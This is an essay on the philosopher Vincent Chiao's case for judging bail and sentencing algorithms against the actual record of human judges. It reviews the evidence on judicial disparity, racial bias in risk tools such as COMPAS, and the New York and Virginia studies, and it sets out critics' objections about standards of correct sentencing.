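# Vincent Chiao's case for judging criminal justice algorithms against human discretion

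## Vincent Chiao's work and the comparison at its centre

Vincent Chiao is a philosopher of criminal law at the University of Toronto who writes about the use of algorithms in bail and sentencing. These algorithms are fixed or machine-learned procedures that turn data about a case into a score, prediction or recommendation. His central claim is that courts should judge such a tool against the actual record of the officials whose decisions it would guide or replace, so a tool that perpetuates racial bias may still be worth adopting if the judges it assists perpetuate more. Chiao has defended this position since 2018, mostly against legal scholars who regard such tools as unfair, unaccountable or opaque.

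### Career and writings

Chiao took a doctorate in philosophy at Northwestern University in 2006 and a law degree at Harvard in 2008, then clerked for a federal appeals judge in Boston. He has taught at Toronto for most of the time since 2011. His curriculum vitae also lists work as an Assistant Crown Attorney, a public prosecutor, in Ontario from October 2017 to January 2018. His first article on algorithms came out later in 2018. He spent 2022–23 at the University of Richmond, then returned to Toronto, where the faculty page, *Vincent Chiao*, lists him as Professor and Associate Dean for graduate programs.

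The writings on algorithms, in order:

- *Predicting Proportionality* (2018) proposes a sentence predictor, a tool that estimates the sentence a typical judge in the jurisdiction would give.
- *Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2019) sets out the comparison with human decisions and answers the main ethical objections.
- *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree on Ends* (2021), with Kiel Brennan-Marquez, takes up decisions whose purpose is itself in dispute.
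- *Transparency at Sentencing* (2022) asks whether human judges are any more transparent than algorithms.
- *Explainability and the Epistemic Division of Labour in Adjudication* (2023), with Martin Heslop, concerns explanation in courts that depend on other people's expertise.
- *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (2023) deals with using facts about groups to decide the cases of individuals.
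- *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* is a chapter that the curriculum vitae lists as forthcoming in a 2025 volume. The abstract of a lecture with the same title, the University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), argues that general rules help people cope with their own bias and limited memory, and may lose value once AI systems without those limits exist.

### What bail and sentencing leave to judgment

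At a bail hearing, a court decides whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. Canadian law allows detention on three grounds: to make sure the person comes to court, to protect the public, and to maintain confidence in the administration of justice. The statute does not specify how a judge should assess these grounds. One judge may give most weight to missed court dates, another to whether the person has a job and somewhere to live. Two judges who agree about the risk may still disagree about how much risk justifies detention.

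After a conviction, the judge chooses a sentence, usually within a range set by the legislature, sometimes with a minimum. Proportionality, the principle that a sentence should match the seriousness of the crime, guides that choice, and in many places so does a guess about whether the person will offend again. Discretion is the freedom the law leaves to officials at these points.

Officials use risk assessment tools when a decision requires a prediction. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* describes the tools as based on regression models of what happened to past offenders. Developers use old records to find which facts were associated with later offending, then give each fact a weight, with criminal history weighted heavily. A new defendant's score is in effect a comparison with people "like" them, as *Precision justice* puts it. Some of the inputs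 are fixed, such as age and prior arrests. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (2026) lists employment, drug use, gang affiliation and "criminal attitudes" among those that can change. The judge still passes the sentence. According to *State v. Loomis* (2017), a Harvard Law Review comment on a Wisconsin case about such scores, the judge typically receives the score in the presentence report, which is the background file on the offender.

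### The comparative test

Chiao's 2019 article starts from the premise that bail courts have to predict whether a defendant will turn up for trial, because detention depends on it. If a court stops using an algorithm, a judge or prosecutor has to make the prediction from the file and experience. The premise is weaker at sentencing, because someone who thinks future crimes should have no bearing on punishment can consistently reject both the algorithm's prediction and the judge's.

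Chiao then argues that human predictors have the same faults. Critics say that a tool built on arrest records will pass on any bias in the policing, but judges read the same records. Critics also say that nobody can see why a complex model produced its score. Chiao replies that the reasons a judge states in public may not be the real reasons for the decision.

A fault that both methods share counts in favour of one only if the other has more of it. A tool that passes on twice as much bias as a judge, for example, is worse than the judge. Chiao's conclusion allows for such differences, since he argues that we should prefer whichever method, even random selection, strikes the better balance of accuracy and fairness. He measures fairness here by racial skew, which is roughly how much a stage of the process changes the racial make-up of the people who pass through it. If one method does better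 on accuracy or fairness and no worse on the other, no trade-off is needed. Otherwise, the trade-off is a moral question for the political community, which statisticians cannot settle.

Chiao would judge algorithms against the "proven track record" of existing institutions, or of "reasonably likely versions" of them. He makes too little of the second phrase. Courts can also improve by cheaper means than adopting an algorithm, such as showing judges how their sentences compare with their colleagues', and a tool ought to beat the improved court as well as the present one.

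Chiao does not claim that tools always outperform people, and some do not. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool used by many US courts, predicted reoffending no more accurately than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Chiao expects the largest gains in routine cases, on which people spend little time, and accepts that a tool may be less sensitive than a good judge to a case's unusual features.

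Chiao does not think that beating the present system is enough. He calls the status quo "deplorable", especially in the United States, and so "a low bar". He also distrusts the incentives of the private firms that build most of these products, and wants public investment or a regulator. His largest concession is about what the technology is used for. The same predictions could direct housing, counselling or drug treatment to people before their troubles turn into criminal cases, and more precise targeting would make such help affordable. Using the technology only to make traditional criminal justice more efficient would be, in Chiao's words, "a grave ethical failing". The comparative test cannot be used to identify that failing, because it only ranks ways of making a decision that someone has already chosen to make.

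### How good is the human record?

The claim that human deciders share the tools' faults is empirical, and the evidence for it is uneven. One much-repeated finding comes from the federal court in Nebraska. Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one judge there gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did "in similar cases". The source is a short note by one of the judges, Richard Kopf, *Judge-Specific Sentencing Data for the District of Nebraska* (2012). Its figures for drug trafficking in the fiscal years 2007 to 2011 are these:

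| Judge | Courthouse | Cases | Mean months | Median months | Within guideline range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bataillon | Omaha | 353 | 76 | 60 | 57.9% |
| Strom | Omaha | 222 | 87 | 64 | 71.9% |
| Smith Camp | Omaha | 535 | 93 | 70 | 71.4% |
| Kopf | Lincoln | 373 | 116 | 120 | 79.7% |
| Urbom | Lincoln | 64 | 117 | 120 | 82.8% |

The median sentence does double, from 60 months to 120, but the mean is only about one and a half times as long. A bigger problem is that the gap is between two courthouses sixty miles apart with separate criminal dockets, while judges in the same building have similar figures. Kopf did not adjust for the seriousness of the cases and called the tables preliminary, so they don't establish that the cases were "similar". The last column is somewhat better evidence. The federal guidelines recommend a range based on the offence and the offender's record, which allows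 for some of the difference between cases, and Bataillon still stayed inside it much less often than the others. But prosecutors request some of the sentences below the range.

TRAC (2012), a data-gathering centre at Syracuse University, reviewed more than 370,000 federal cases before 885 judges and found wide, hard-to-explain differences within districts. But it assumed that judges in the same district see a similar mix of cases, which the example of Lincoln and Omaha puts in doubt. Kopf also found 321 defendants in the database with no identified judge, and their sentences were the highest of all. Ryan Scott's 2010 study of federal judges in Boston is probably the best evidence of the group, because those judges were assigned cases at random, which avoids the problem of case mix. Scott found that the effect of the judge's identity on the sentence more than doubled in the years after the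 guidelines stopped being binding.

Some researchers have tested whether irrelevant factors influence judges' decisions, which would be more embarrassing than inconsistency. In a famous study of time of day, Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges and found that favourable decisions fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to nearly zero by its end, then recovered after a meal break. Two criticisms make it unwise to rely much on this as evidence that hunger affects judges. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come up last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that judges who merely avoid starting a long case just before a break could produce much of the same pattern.

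Experiments are harder to explain away. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, points to work on anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. In one experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues (2006), German legal professionals read a shoplifting case and threw dice that the researchers had loaded. Those who threw a high number gave about eight months on average, and those who threw a low one gave about five. The case was hypothetical, and a real hearing includes more information that could offset the effect of an arbitrary number. But both groups read the same case, so its facts cannot explain the gap.

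Race is the influence that matters most to Chiao, who cites studies finding that racial disparity rose after the Supreme Court made the federal guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005). Using regressions, the US Sentencing Commission estimated that the gap between the sentences of Black and white men in comparable cases grew from around 5 per cent shortly before the ruling to nearly 20 per cent after 2007. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi disputed this in 2013. The Commission had compared people who faced similar recommended sentences, but a recommendation already reflects the prosecutor's charges and the plea bargain, so the comparison missed any bias in those. It had also compared whole periods without separating the ruling's effect from other trends. Starr and Rehavi followed cases from arrest onwards and looked for a change around the ruling itself. They found a persistent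 gap that they could not explain, but no increase.

Their result doesn't undermine Chiao's premise, because a persistent gap is bad enough to support it. But it weakens the further idea that tying judges more closely to a formula would narrow the gap. It also shifts some of the suspicion from judges to prosecutors, whose choices a sentencing tool would not change.

### Better by what standard?

Even if the human record is as poor as Chiao thinks, one still has to say what would count as improving on it. Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar raise this objection directly against Chiao in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* (2022), a chapter subtitled "Humans against Machines". They accept that a change can be worthwhile even if it improves only a little on the status quo, but they argue that one needs to know the ideal towards which a change moves to recognise it as an improvement.

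To compare algorithms with human discretion, Chiao needs a scale but not an account of the ideal. Amartya Sen has pointed out that one can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest. Van Wingerden and Plesničar propose legitimacy as their scale, and they agree with Chiao on some parts of it. In their Leiden Law Blog post, *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine*, they describe human judges as inconsistent and add that "the judge's brain is in fact also a black box". But they credit judges with the ability to convey a moral message to the offender, which measures of accuracy and racial skew would not capture.

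Jesper Ryberg, a Danish philosopher of punishment, makes the more damaging version of the objection, which is that nobody has the scale for sentencing either. Ryberg tries three scales. On the first, the best algorithm is the one that comes closest to what human judges would do. This fails because judges make mistakes. If bias leads a judge to give eight months where the unbiased sentence is six, an algorithm that gives six does better but scores worse on this scale.

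A second scale ranks algorithms by how well their sentences fit the correct theory of punishment. This standard is hard to dispute but, for now, nearly useless, because people disagree about which theory is correct. Retributivists think punishment should give offenders what they deserve, while consequentialists justify it by its effects. Neither camp can say whether a particular burglar should serve six months or seven.

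Many theorists in both camps agree that courts punish too harshly, so the last criterion Ryberg considers is to prefer the more lenient algorithm. This works until each algorithm is more lenient than the other for some offenders. Suppose one would give three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months and the other 4, 3 and 9, and all six terms are too long. The second is harsher on two of the three people but a month shorter in total. Ryberg knows of no retributivist account that determines which is worse, and expects real products to differ in roughly this way.

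The philosopher Thomas Douglas answered with his Expert Agreement Criterion. Experts with different views of punishment each give what they think is the best sentence in a range of cases. The mean or median of their answers in each case becomes the target, and the algorithm to prefer is the one whose sentences are closer to the targets overall. Douglas offers this as a rule of thumb that is very likely to pick the right algorithm, but he does not claim that a sentence is right because it matches the average.

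Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, gives three replies. First, experts disagree about the type of punishment as well as its length, and prison can't be averaged with an alternative to prison. Second, a compromise is not obviously closer to the truth. If a consequentialist says one year and a retributivist says three, both will think two years is wrong. Third, many experts have no figure to contribute because their theories do not yield one.

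The reply about compromise seems the weakest of these. If one of the two experts is right and nobody knows which, a two-year sentence is certain to be wrong by one year, while siding with either expert risks being wrong by two. Whether avoiding the larger error justifies averaging depends on whether two years of excess punishment is more than twice as bad as one, and Ryberg observes elsewhere that no one has defended a view of that kind. The point about missing figures is harder to answer. A survey can collect numbers from experts whose theories do not supply them, but those numbers are hunches, which are roughly what the tool was supposed to discipline.

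Chiao's own two measures work fairly well at bail despite all this, because the law names the events that matter and a person either comes to court or does not. Without a record of such events, we can learn very little from a disagreement between human and machine. In a 2025 pilot, *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, language models placed 47 per cent of their ratings in the upper part of the risk scale, while human professionals placed 30 per cent there. Only later conduct could show whose ratings were more accurate. Courts have a record of that conduct for the people they release, but not for those they detain.

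Accuracy is still not enough to judge by, as Ryberg has argued about risk assessment in general, because the two kinds of mistake differ in the harm they do. Suppose judges' decisions contain 100 needless detentions and 100 releases that go wrong, while a tool's contain 150 and 30. The tool makes fewer mistakes overall but needlessly jails 50 more people. Chiao's measure allows the two errors to be weighted, but someone has to choose the weights unless the tool does at least as well as judges on both. Detentions on the Canadian ground of public confidence are even harder to assess, since no later event shows whether a detention was needed to preserve that confidence.

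In sentencing, no later event shows what the right term was. A tool can predict what a typical judge would give, and researchers can measure how accurately it does so, but whether the typical judge's sentence is right is part of what is in question. The comparison can still reveal some faults. When a throw of the dice moves a shoplifter's sentence from five months to eight, the two sentences cannot both be right, and we can know this without knowing what the right sentence is. A tool that removed such influences would correct a real defect, though the sentences it recommended might all still be too long.

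## Whether algorithms entrench racial bias

Critics of risk assessment tools most often object that the tools carry past disparities in policing into future punishment. If police patrol one group's streets more heavily, members of that group are arrested more often for the same conduct, and a tool trained on arrest records will rate them as riskier. Courts then detain more of them, and police can cite the scores and the new arrests as reasons to keep patrolling the same streets.

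Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a year, and the police spend 60 per cent of their patrol time in one of them. If arrests are proportional to patrol time, 60 per cent of the arrests will come from that district. A force that uses those arrests to plan next year's patrols will send 60 per cent of its officers back there. The new arrests will match the forecast, so nobody could tell from the arrest records alone that the two districts have the same number of offences.

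Leaving race out of a tool does little to prevent racial bias, because prior arrests carry much of the same information. *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, by the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2019), describes a Chicago police list that ranked people by their risk of involvement in a shooting. The list used eight facts about each person, excluding race and gender, but critics still condemned it for directing police attention disproportionately at African American men. Scott Levy of the Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, made a similar complaint about New York's bail tool in *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*: "You're codifying these structural inequalities into the tool."

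Some developers train their tools on convictions instead of arrests. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* defends this choice on the ground that a wrongful arrest then doesn't count as reoffending. But conviction data still omit guilty people whom the police never looked for, and if patrols are uneven, those omissions will be uneven too.

Chiao accepts most of this argument. He says one group might have a higher arrest rate than another because its members behave more aggressively, for reasons unrelated to bias, or because the police watch them more closely. He thinks differences in conduct explain the gap between men and women fairly well. The racial gap in drug arrests looks more like a product of surveillance, since surveys suggest that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates while Black users are more likely to end up in the criminal process. Chiao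 agrees that using arrest rates to predict crime can be unfair where surveillance explains the gap.

Chiao's reply that judges read the same arrest records answers those who simply want to go back to judges, but it doesn't show that judges pass on as much of the bias as a tool does. A judge who knows that police sweep a certain block every weekend can discount an arrest made there, while a simple tool gives every arrest the same weight. Judges can also give a record too much weight, and the New York evidence described below suggests that they do this more often than they discount unreliable arrests.

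### Measuring the bias that a stage adds

Chiao measures racial skew separately at each stage of the criminal process. The skew a stage adds is the difference between a group's share of the people entering that stage and the group's share of those treated harshly there.

Suppose 1,000 people come before a bail court after arrest, and 400 of them belong to group A. The judges and a tool would each detain 300.

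| | Judges | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 300 | 300 |
| Detained from group A | 150 (50%) | 120 (40%) |
| Added racial skew | 10 points | 0 |
| Released | 700 | 700 |
| Rearrested after release | 140 (20%) | 105 (15%) |

The tool wins on both accuracy and skew.

Suppose that group A makes up 40 per cent of arrestees only because of heavy policing, and that even-handed policing would have made it 30 per cent. The tool's added skew is still zero, because Chiao measures from the people who actually arrive in court. On his measure, the unfairness belongs to the policing stage. That is reasonable, but measuring skew at the policing stage requires knowing how much crime each group commits, and usually nobody knows that.

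The tool still has less skew than the judges. Measured from 30 per cent, it is 10 points over and they are 20 points over. But zero skew may now be the wrong target. If police arrest members of A on weaker grounds than other people, the average arrestee from A is less dangerous, and fewer than 40 per cent of the people a fair court detained would be from A.

The damage to the accuracy score is worse, because police also produce the record of rearrests. Suppose they catch every released member of A who offends again but only half of the other offenders. If the judges' 140 rearrests consisted of 120 people from A and 20 others, there would be 160 actual offenders. If the tool's 105 consisted of 40 from A and 65 others, there would be 170. Using the tool would then lead to fewer rearrests but more crime. These numbers are deliberately extreme, but a court with only the rearrest figures could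 not rule them out.

Chiao's measure also leaves out who bears the mistakes. Huq describes the best-known dispute about this, over COMPAS. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined the scores of roughly 10,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 45 per cent of the Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of the white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

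A tool's high-risk label can be equally accurate for two groups and still be wrongly applied to a larger share of one group's non-reoffenders. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 people in one group go on to reoffend, as do 20 of 100 in another. The tool labels 60 people in the first group high risk, 42 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 14 of them correctly. The label is right 70 per cent of the time in both groups. Yet the tool wrongly labels 18 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 36 per cent, and only 6 of the 80 in the second, or 7.5 per cent. Huq explains that under most plausible conditions no tool can equalise both rates. The same arithmetic applies to judges' predictions, so it gives no reason to prefer judges. But anyone who runs Chiao's comparison has to decide which of the two rates should be equal across groups.

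Chiao admits that his measure has a narrow purpose. He writes that even if no stage of the process added skew, economic, social and political disadvantage could still affect who takes part in crime. A neutral process would not remedy that.

### The New York bail study

Chiao's main evidence that a tool can beat judges on both counts comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors. They used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, about 758,000 of which involved a decision on pretrial release. Their machine-learning model used a defendant's age, current charge and prior record to estimate the risk that the defendant would miss court. They then tested the model on cases they hadn't used to train it.

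Any such test is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Judges may have jailed some people for good reasons missing from the data, such as how they behaved in the courtroom. Kleinberg and his colleagues relied on the fact that New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges release many more people than others. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and let the model choose which of them to jail, until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They knew the outcome for everyone in this pool. The model's choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did.

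For their main estimates, they re-ranked all defendants, using the outcomes of similar people whom judges had released to infer outcomes for those who were jailed. They estimated that the model could reduce crime by 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, because New York law does not let judges consider danger to the public when setting bail.

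Chiao's summary simplifies the result on race. Black people made up about 49 per cent of the defendants and 57 per cent of those whom judges jailed. Without a racial constraint, the model would have jailed a group that was about 60 per cent Black, slightly worse than the judges. The disparity fell when the researchers required the model to jail each racial group at the same rate, and the estimated fall in crime shrank only to about 23 per cent. So the study shows that a tool can be more accurate and less skewed than judges if its designers make it so. But when the groups' average risk scores differ, a court has to use different cut-offs for different races to meet such a constraint, and Huq warns that this would raise constitutional concerns in the United States.

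The study was a simulation, and Chiao said that it would count in favour of algorithms "if this result turns out to be robust". Later researchers have partly confirmed it. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the 758,027 decisions to test whether judges only look inaccurate because they weigh detention and release differently from the model's designers. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that the decisions of at least 32 per cent of the judges were inconsistent with "expected utility maximization". Roughly, this means that their choices could not be explained by any stable way of weighing the costs combined with accurate beliefs about risk. The finding leaves open whether the other judges were making mistakes.

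*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses the near-random assignment of New York judges to estimate each racial group's average risk of pretrial misconduct. It attributes two-thirds of the gap between Black and white release rates to unequal treatment of people who posed the same risk. This finding supports Chiao's low opinion of judges' record. It also exposes a flaw in his measure, which would count the whole gap as skew, including the third that reflects differences in recorded risk.

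In NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges in a US city who saw an algorithm's recommendations between 2016 and 2020 and could override them. Only a small fraction of the judges outperformed the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, adds that the weaker judges were much more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though such an address did little to predict misconduct. The better judges seem to have used more informative details from the case file, but with only 62 judges the evidence for this is suggestive. A court that knew which judges were better could outperform both the average judge and the algorithm.

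### What judges do with the scores

Kleinberg and his colleagues imagined a model that replaced judges. In practice, courts usually give the score to a judge, who may ignore it, so the racial effect depends on both the score and how the judge uses it.

Virginia has the longest record of using risk scores at sentencing. In the early 2000s its courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Judging Risk* reports that 46 per cent of eligible offenders scored as low risk in 2016. Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar, examined more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drugs, fraud and larceny. According to Tulane University's January 2024 press release, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the tool's advice raised low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding incarceration by 16 per cent for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6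 per cent for larceny. But when the tool recommended an alternative such as probation, judges more often declined to grant it to Black offenders. Black offenders were 6 per cent less likely to get probation than otherwise similar offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer.

Comparing Black and white offenders who received the same recommendation can reveal bias in judges' decisions, but not in the recommendations themselves. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) examined both in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. They compared offenders eligible for scoring with others who were not, before and after Virginia introduced the tool. Black defendants had substantially higher scores, even after the researchers accounted for differences in the sentences the state's guidelines recommended.

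Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool had changed the racial gap in sentences, although they could not rule out a moderate increase. In the courts that responded most to the scores, the gap grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Simulations suggested that the gap might have widened slightly if judges had followed every recommendation, but this result was not robust.

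Virginia also gained little from the tool. In the 2024 published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. Shorter terms for people with low scores had come along with longer terms for people with high ones. Ho says that following the tool's advice reduces reoffending, because about 14 per cent of low-risk offenders reoffended when the judge followed the advice and nearly 26 per cent when the judge chose incarceration. But the judges may have incarcerated people whose files contained some real cause for worry, so the difference doesn't show that the advice was better.

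One reason was that the tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges show young defendants the same leniency in bail decisions. If so, some of what studies like Kleinberg's count as bad prediction may be deliberate leniency.

The best recent field evidence comes from New York City and is much more favourable to the tool. Goh, Rempel and Weill's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2025) examines 251,917 bail decisions from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool predicts only whether people will come back to court. It recommended release on a simple promise to return for 87 per cent of Black, 88 per cent of Hispanic and 85 per cent of white defendants, so by Chiao's measure its recommendations added almost no racial skew. In violent felony cases where the tool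 recommended release, judges granted it to 43 per cent of white, 32 per cent of Hispanic and 26 per cent of Black defendants.

After adjusting for other factors, Goh and colleagues still found a gap of 9 percentage points between Black and white defendants. They concluded that judges gave too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, both of which the tool had already taken into account. This is direct evidence that these judges exaggerated a tainted record rather than discounting it. But New York law tells judges to consider some factors that the tool leaves out, and the researchers could not tell whether the judges had looked at the tool's recommendation. The figures are therefore good evidence of how the two ways of deciding differ, which is what the comparative test requires, but poor evidence of what happens when a court adopts a tool.

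The contrast with Virginia is probably partly due to what each tool predicts. The court itself records whether a defendant appeared, and that record does not depend on where police patrol. Poverty can still make it harder to get to court, but the feedback argument is much weaker against predictions of attendance than against predictions of rearrest.

The way a court presents a prediction can also affect judges' decisions. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes research in Kentucky, where judges changed their bail decisions after the state added recommendations to the scores, although the predictions stayed the same. To separate such effects, researchers need to compare judges alone, judges with a tool and the tool alone. *Triage Score* (2026) sets out a method for doing so with data from a randomised trial in Utah. The researchers had all the information the judges had, so hidden reasons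 for a decision are less likely to distort the comparison.

### Critics who want a different question

Huq thinks the main reason to care about race in criminal justice is that punishment helps keep racial minorities in a subordinate position, which measures of skew and error don't capture. Imprisonment harms children, families and neighbourhoods as well as the prisoner, and in the United States those harms fall mostly on minorities. He would therefore judge a tool by the net burden it places on a minority over time. For serious crimes he accepts a single risk cut-off, because most of the harms and benefits fall on the offender and the victim. For minor crimes, where the harm to the surrounding community is relatively large, he favours different cut-offs for different racial groups.

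Chiao could accept much of this and add long-run burden to the things being compared. But he would have to change his measure, because skew does not reflect how many people a court detains. In the invented example, the judges detained 150 people from A. A harsher tool that detained 500 people, 40 per cent of them from A, would have no skew but would put 200 members of A in jail. As Huq acknowledges, governments collect little information about the wider harms of detention, so nobody could currently carry out his test with much precision.

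In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Sandra Mayson partly agrees with Chiao. She argues that all prediction projects the past into the future, so a court that rejects algorithms in favour of judges still relies on the past, but with less precision. But Chiao assumes that bail courts must predict risk, and Mayson denies that the law should always require it. If the available data do not fairly represent who commits serious crime, she sees no basis for judges or algorithms to predict it, and no justification for detaining people based on such predictions.

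The comparative test does not resolve this objection, because Mayson objects to how courts use predictions. Chiao can fairly reply that a bail judge has to apply the law as it stands, and that the less biased prediction is better in the meantime. But that is advice for judges, and a legislature could still narrow the grounds for detention. Where the data are good enough, Mayson wants officials to respond to risk with support rather than restraint wherever possible. Chiao's remarks about housing and drug treatment show that he shares this hope, but he treats providing support as a further use for the technology, while Mayson treats it as the main remedy for racial disparity.

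Ngozi Okidegbe, in *Discredited Data* (2022), objects to the source of the data. Developers build pretrial tools entirely from the records of police, courts and pretrial agencies, and Okidegbe argues that this would produce unjust results even if those records were free of bias. Developers have traditionally dismissed what people who live with the consequences of detention know about safety and harm. Chiao's usual reply, that judges rely on the same official records, is true but insufficient here, because the comparison between judges and tools also relies on those records. Surveys of crime victims, or of families with a member in pretrial detention, could supply some of the missing knowledge. Researchers could use these surveys to score both judges and tools, and the ranking might differ from one based on rearrest figures.

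## Consistent sentences and treatment as an individual

A court could remove every racial disparity and still give two similar burglars very different sentences because different judges heard their cases. Chiao's first proposal about algorithms, a sentence predictor he proposed in 2018, addresses this problem. Some critics object that it could make sentences more uniform without making them better. Others object to deciding one person's case by looking at the outcomes of other people's cases.

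### How the sentence predictor would work

Courts would first build a dataset of past cases, with the facts relevant to each sentence and the sentence the judge gave. A judge with a new case would enter its facts and receive a prediction of the typical sentence. Ryberg quotes Chiao's description of this prediction as a "particularized snapshot of the central tendency" in similar cases. The judge could follow the prediction or depart from it, and would have to give reasons for the sentence to prevent rubber-stamping. The court would then add the new sentence to the dataset, so later predictions would reflect changes in judges' sentencing.

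Chiao wants judges to set the algorithm's prediction aside in highly unusual cases, which psychologists call "broken leg" cases. Someone who goes to the cinema every Friday will probably go this Friday, but not if she broke her leg on Thursday.

In the abstract of a March 2018 talk at Toronto, also called *Predicting Proportionality*, Chiao stressed that the tool predicts the behaviour of judges, not defendants. A risk assessment estimates what an offender will do after release, while the sentence predictor estimates what other judges would do with the same file. The offender's chance of reoffending therefore affects the predicted sentence only as far as judges already take it into account.

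The legal scholars Bagaric and Wolf would instead program the principles of sentencing directly, as a list of aggravating and mitigating factors with fixed weights. In *Predicting Proportionality*, Chiao objects that this treats a sentence as a sum of separate factors. Philosophers known as particularists deny that moral judgment works this way, because the same fact can count in opposite directions in different cases. For example, being the victim's parent may make an assault worse but a mercy killing more forgivable. Chiao's tool needs only some regular connection between the facts of cases and the sentences judges give, so it can be used without settling this dispute. Chiao says it would be "rather disturbing" if there were no such connection.

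Whether judges would pay attention is less certain. Chiao reports that earlier efforts in Canada to give judges systematic information about sentencing ended because judges were indifferent. In some places judges follow advisory guidelines about as often as stricter ones, but elsewhere advisory guidelines have proved irrelevant.

### Disagreement about what punishment is for

Brennan-Marquez and Chiao (2021), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree About Ends*, argue that when officials disagree about the purpose of a decision, their disagreement is a reason to delegate it to a machine, although other considerations may outweigh that reason. This is nearly the opposite of the view, held by many people, that machines should take over only tasks whose purpose is agreed.

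Their reason is that people should be able to predict how the law will treat them. Suppose one judge sentences to deter others and gives a certain burglar 12 months, a second tries to match the seriousness of the crime and gives 24, and a third wants to keep burglars off the streets and gives 36. Each judge may be consistent, but a defendant who doesn't yet know which judge will hear the case can't tell which sentence to expect and, unlike a lawyer who appears every week, has no experience of the judges. A tool trained on all three judges' decisions would predict about 24 months whoever was presiding.

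The argument has some force in Canada, where the criminal code lists several purposes of sentencing. A legislature could also end the sentencing lottery by choosing one purpose, and voters could then challenge its choice. Chiao's own tool is advisory, so it would reduce the lottery without ending it. The larger difficulty is that predictable sentences can still be wrong.

### Converging on the wrong sentence

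Ryberg assumes for the sake of argument that the tool would bring judges' sentences closer together, and asks whether this would be an improvement. Suppose the proportionate sentence for an offence is 20 months, and five judges would sentence it as follows.

| Judge | Months without tool | Error | Months with tool | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 26 | 6 |
| B | 24 | 4 | 28 | 8 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
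| D | 36 | 16 | 32 | 12 |
| E | 42 | 22 | 34 | 14 |

The average sentence is 30 months with or without the tool. Two sentences are within four months of the right one without the tool, but none is when judges use it. With the tool, the offenders before judges D and E serve a total of 12 months less, while those before A and B serve a total of 12 months more.

Andreas von Hirsch, a retributivist who did much to develop the modern idea of proportionality, held that even the most serious crimes should seldom carry more than five years in prison. Anyone who agrees with him must expect the tool to pull some fairly good sentences towards an average that is too harsh.

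The tool does slightly better on the invented figures. The average error falls from 10.8 months to 10, and the worst falls from 22 to 14. The fall in the worst error matters more if each additional month of undeserved prison is worse than the one before. Ryberg says nobody has defended that view, but many people would think it worse to imprison one offender for 50 months too long than five for 10 months too long.

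The most promising of the replies Ryberg considers is that equal treatment has value in itself, even when everyone's sentence is too long. Equal treatment cannot be all that matters, since a court that gave every petty thief 25 years would be treating them equally. Nor can it always take priority over getting the sentence right, or a court that had wrongly given one thief 20 years would have to do the same to the next. But if getting the sentence right always takes priority, a tiny improvement in the average sentence would justify any amount of disparity. The remaining option is to weigh the two values against each other, and Ryberg says nobody has worked out how.

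This is a problem for a general theory of sentencing, but less of one for Chiao. As Ryberg describes it, Chiao's tool leaves the average error unchanged. If the average error is no worse and equal treatment has any value, the narrower spread is better, however much equality is worth. Equality has to be weighed against accuracy only when a reform lowers the average error but widens the spread, or the reverse.

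Another reply is that disparity has bad consequences, because it may undermine confidence in the courts. Ryberg answers that the public may not notice disparity without an obvious pattern, and that different sentences for equally serious crimes can sometimes do good, such as when one offender is more dangerous. Ryberg also considers training the tool on ideal sentences instead of actual ones. That would remove the objection, but someone would have to produce a very large number of ideal sentences. With too few, the tool might group professional bank robbers with purse snatchers.

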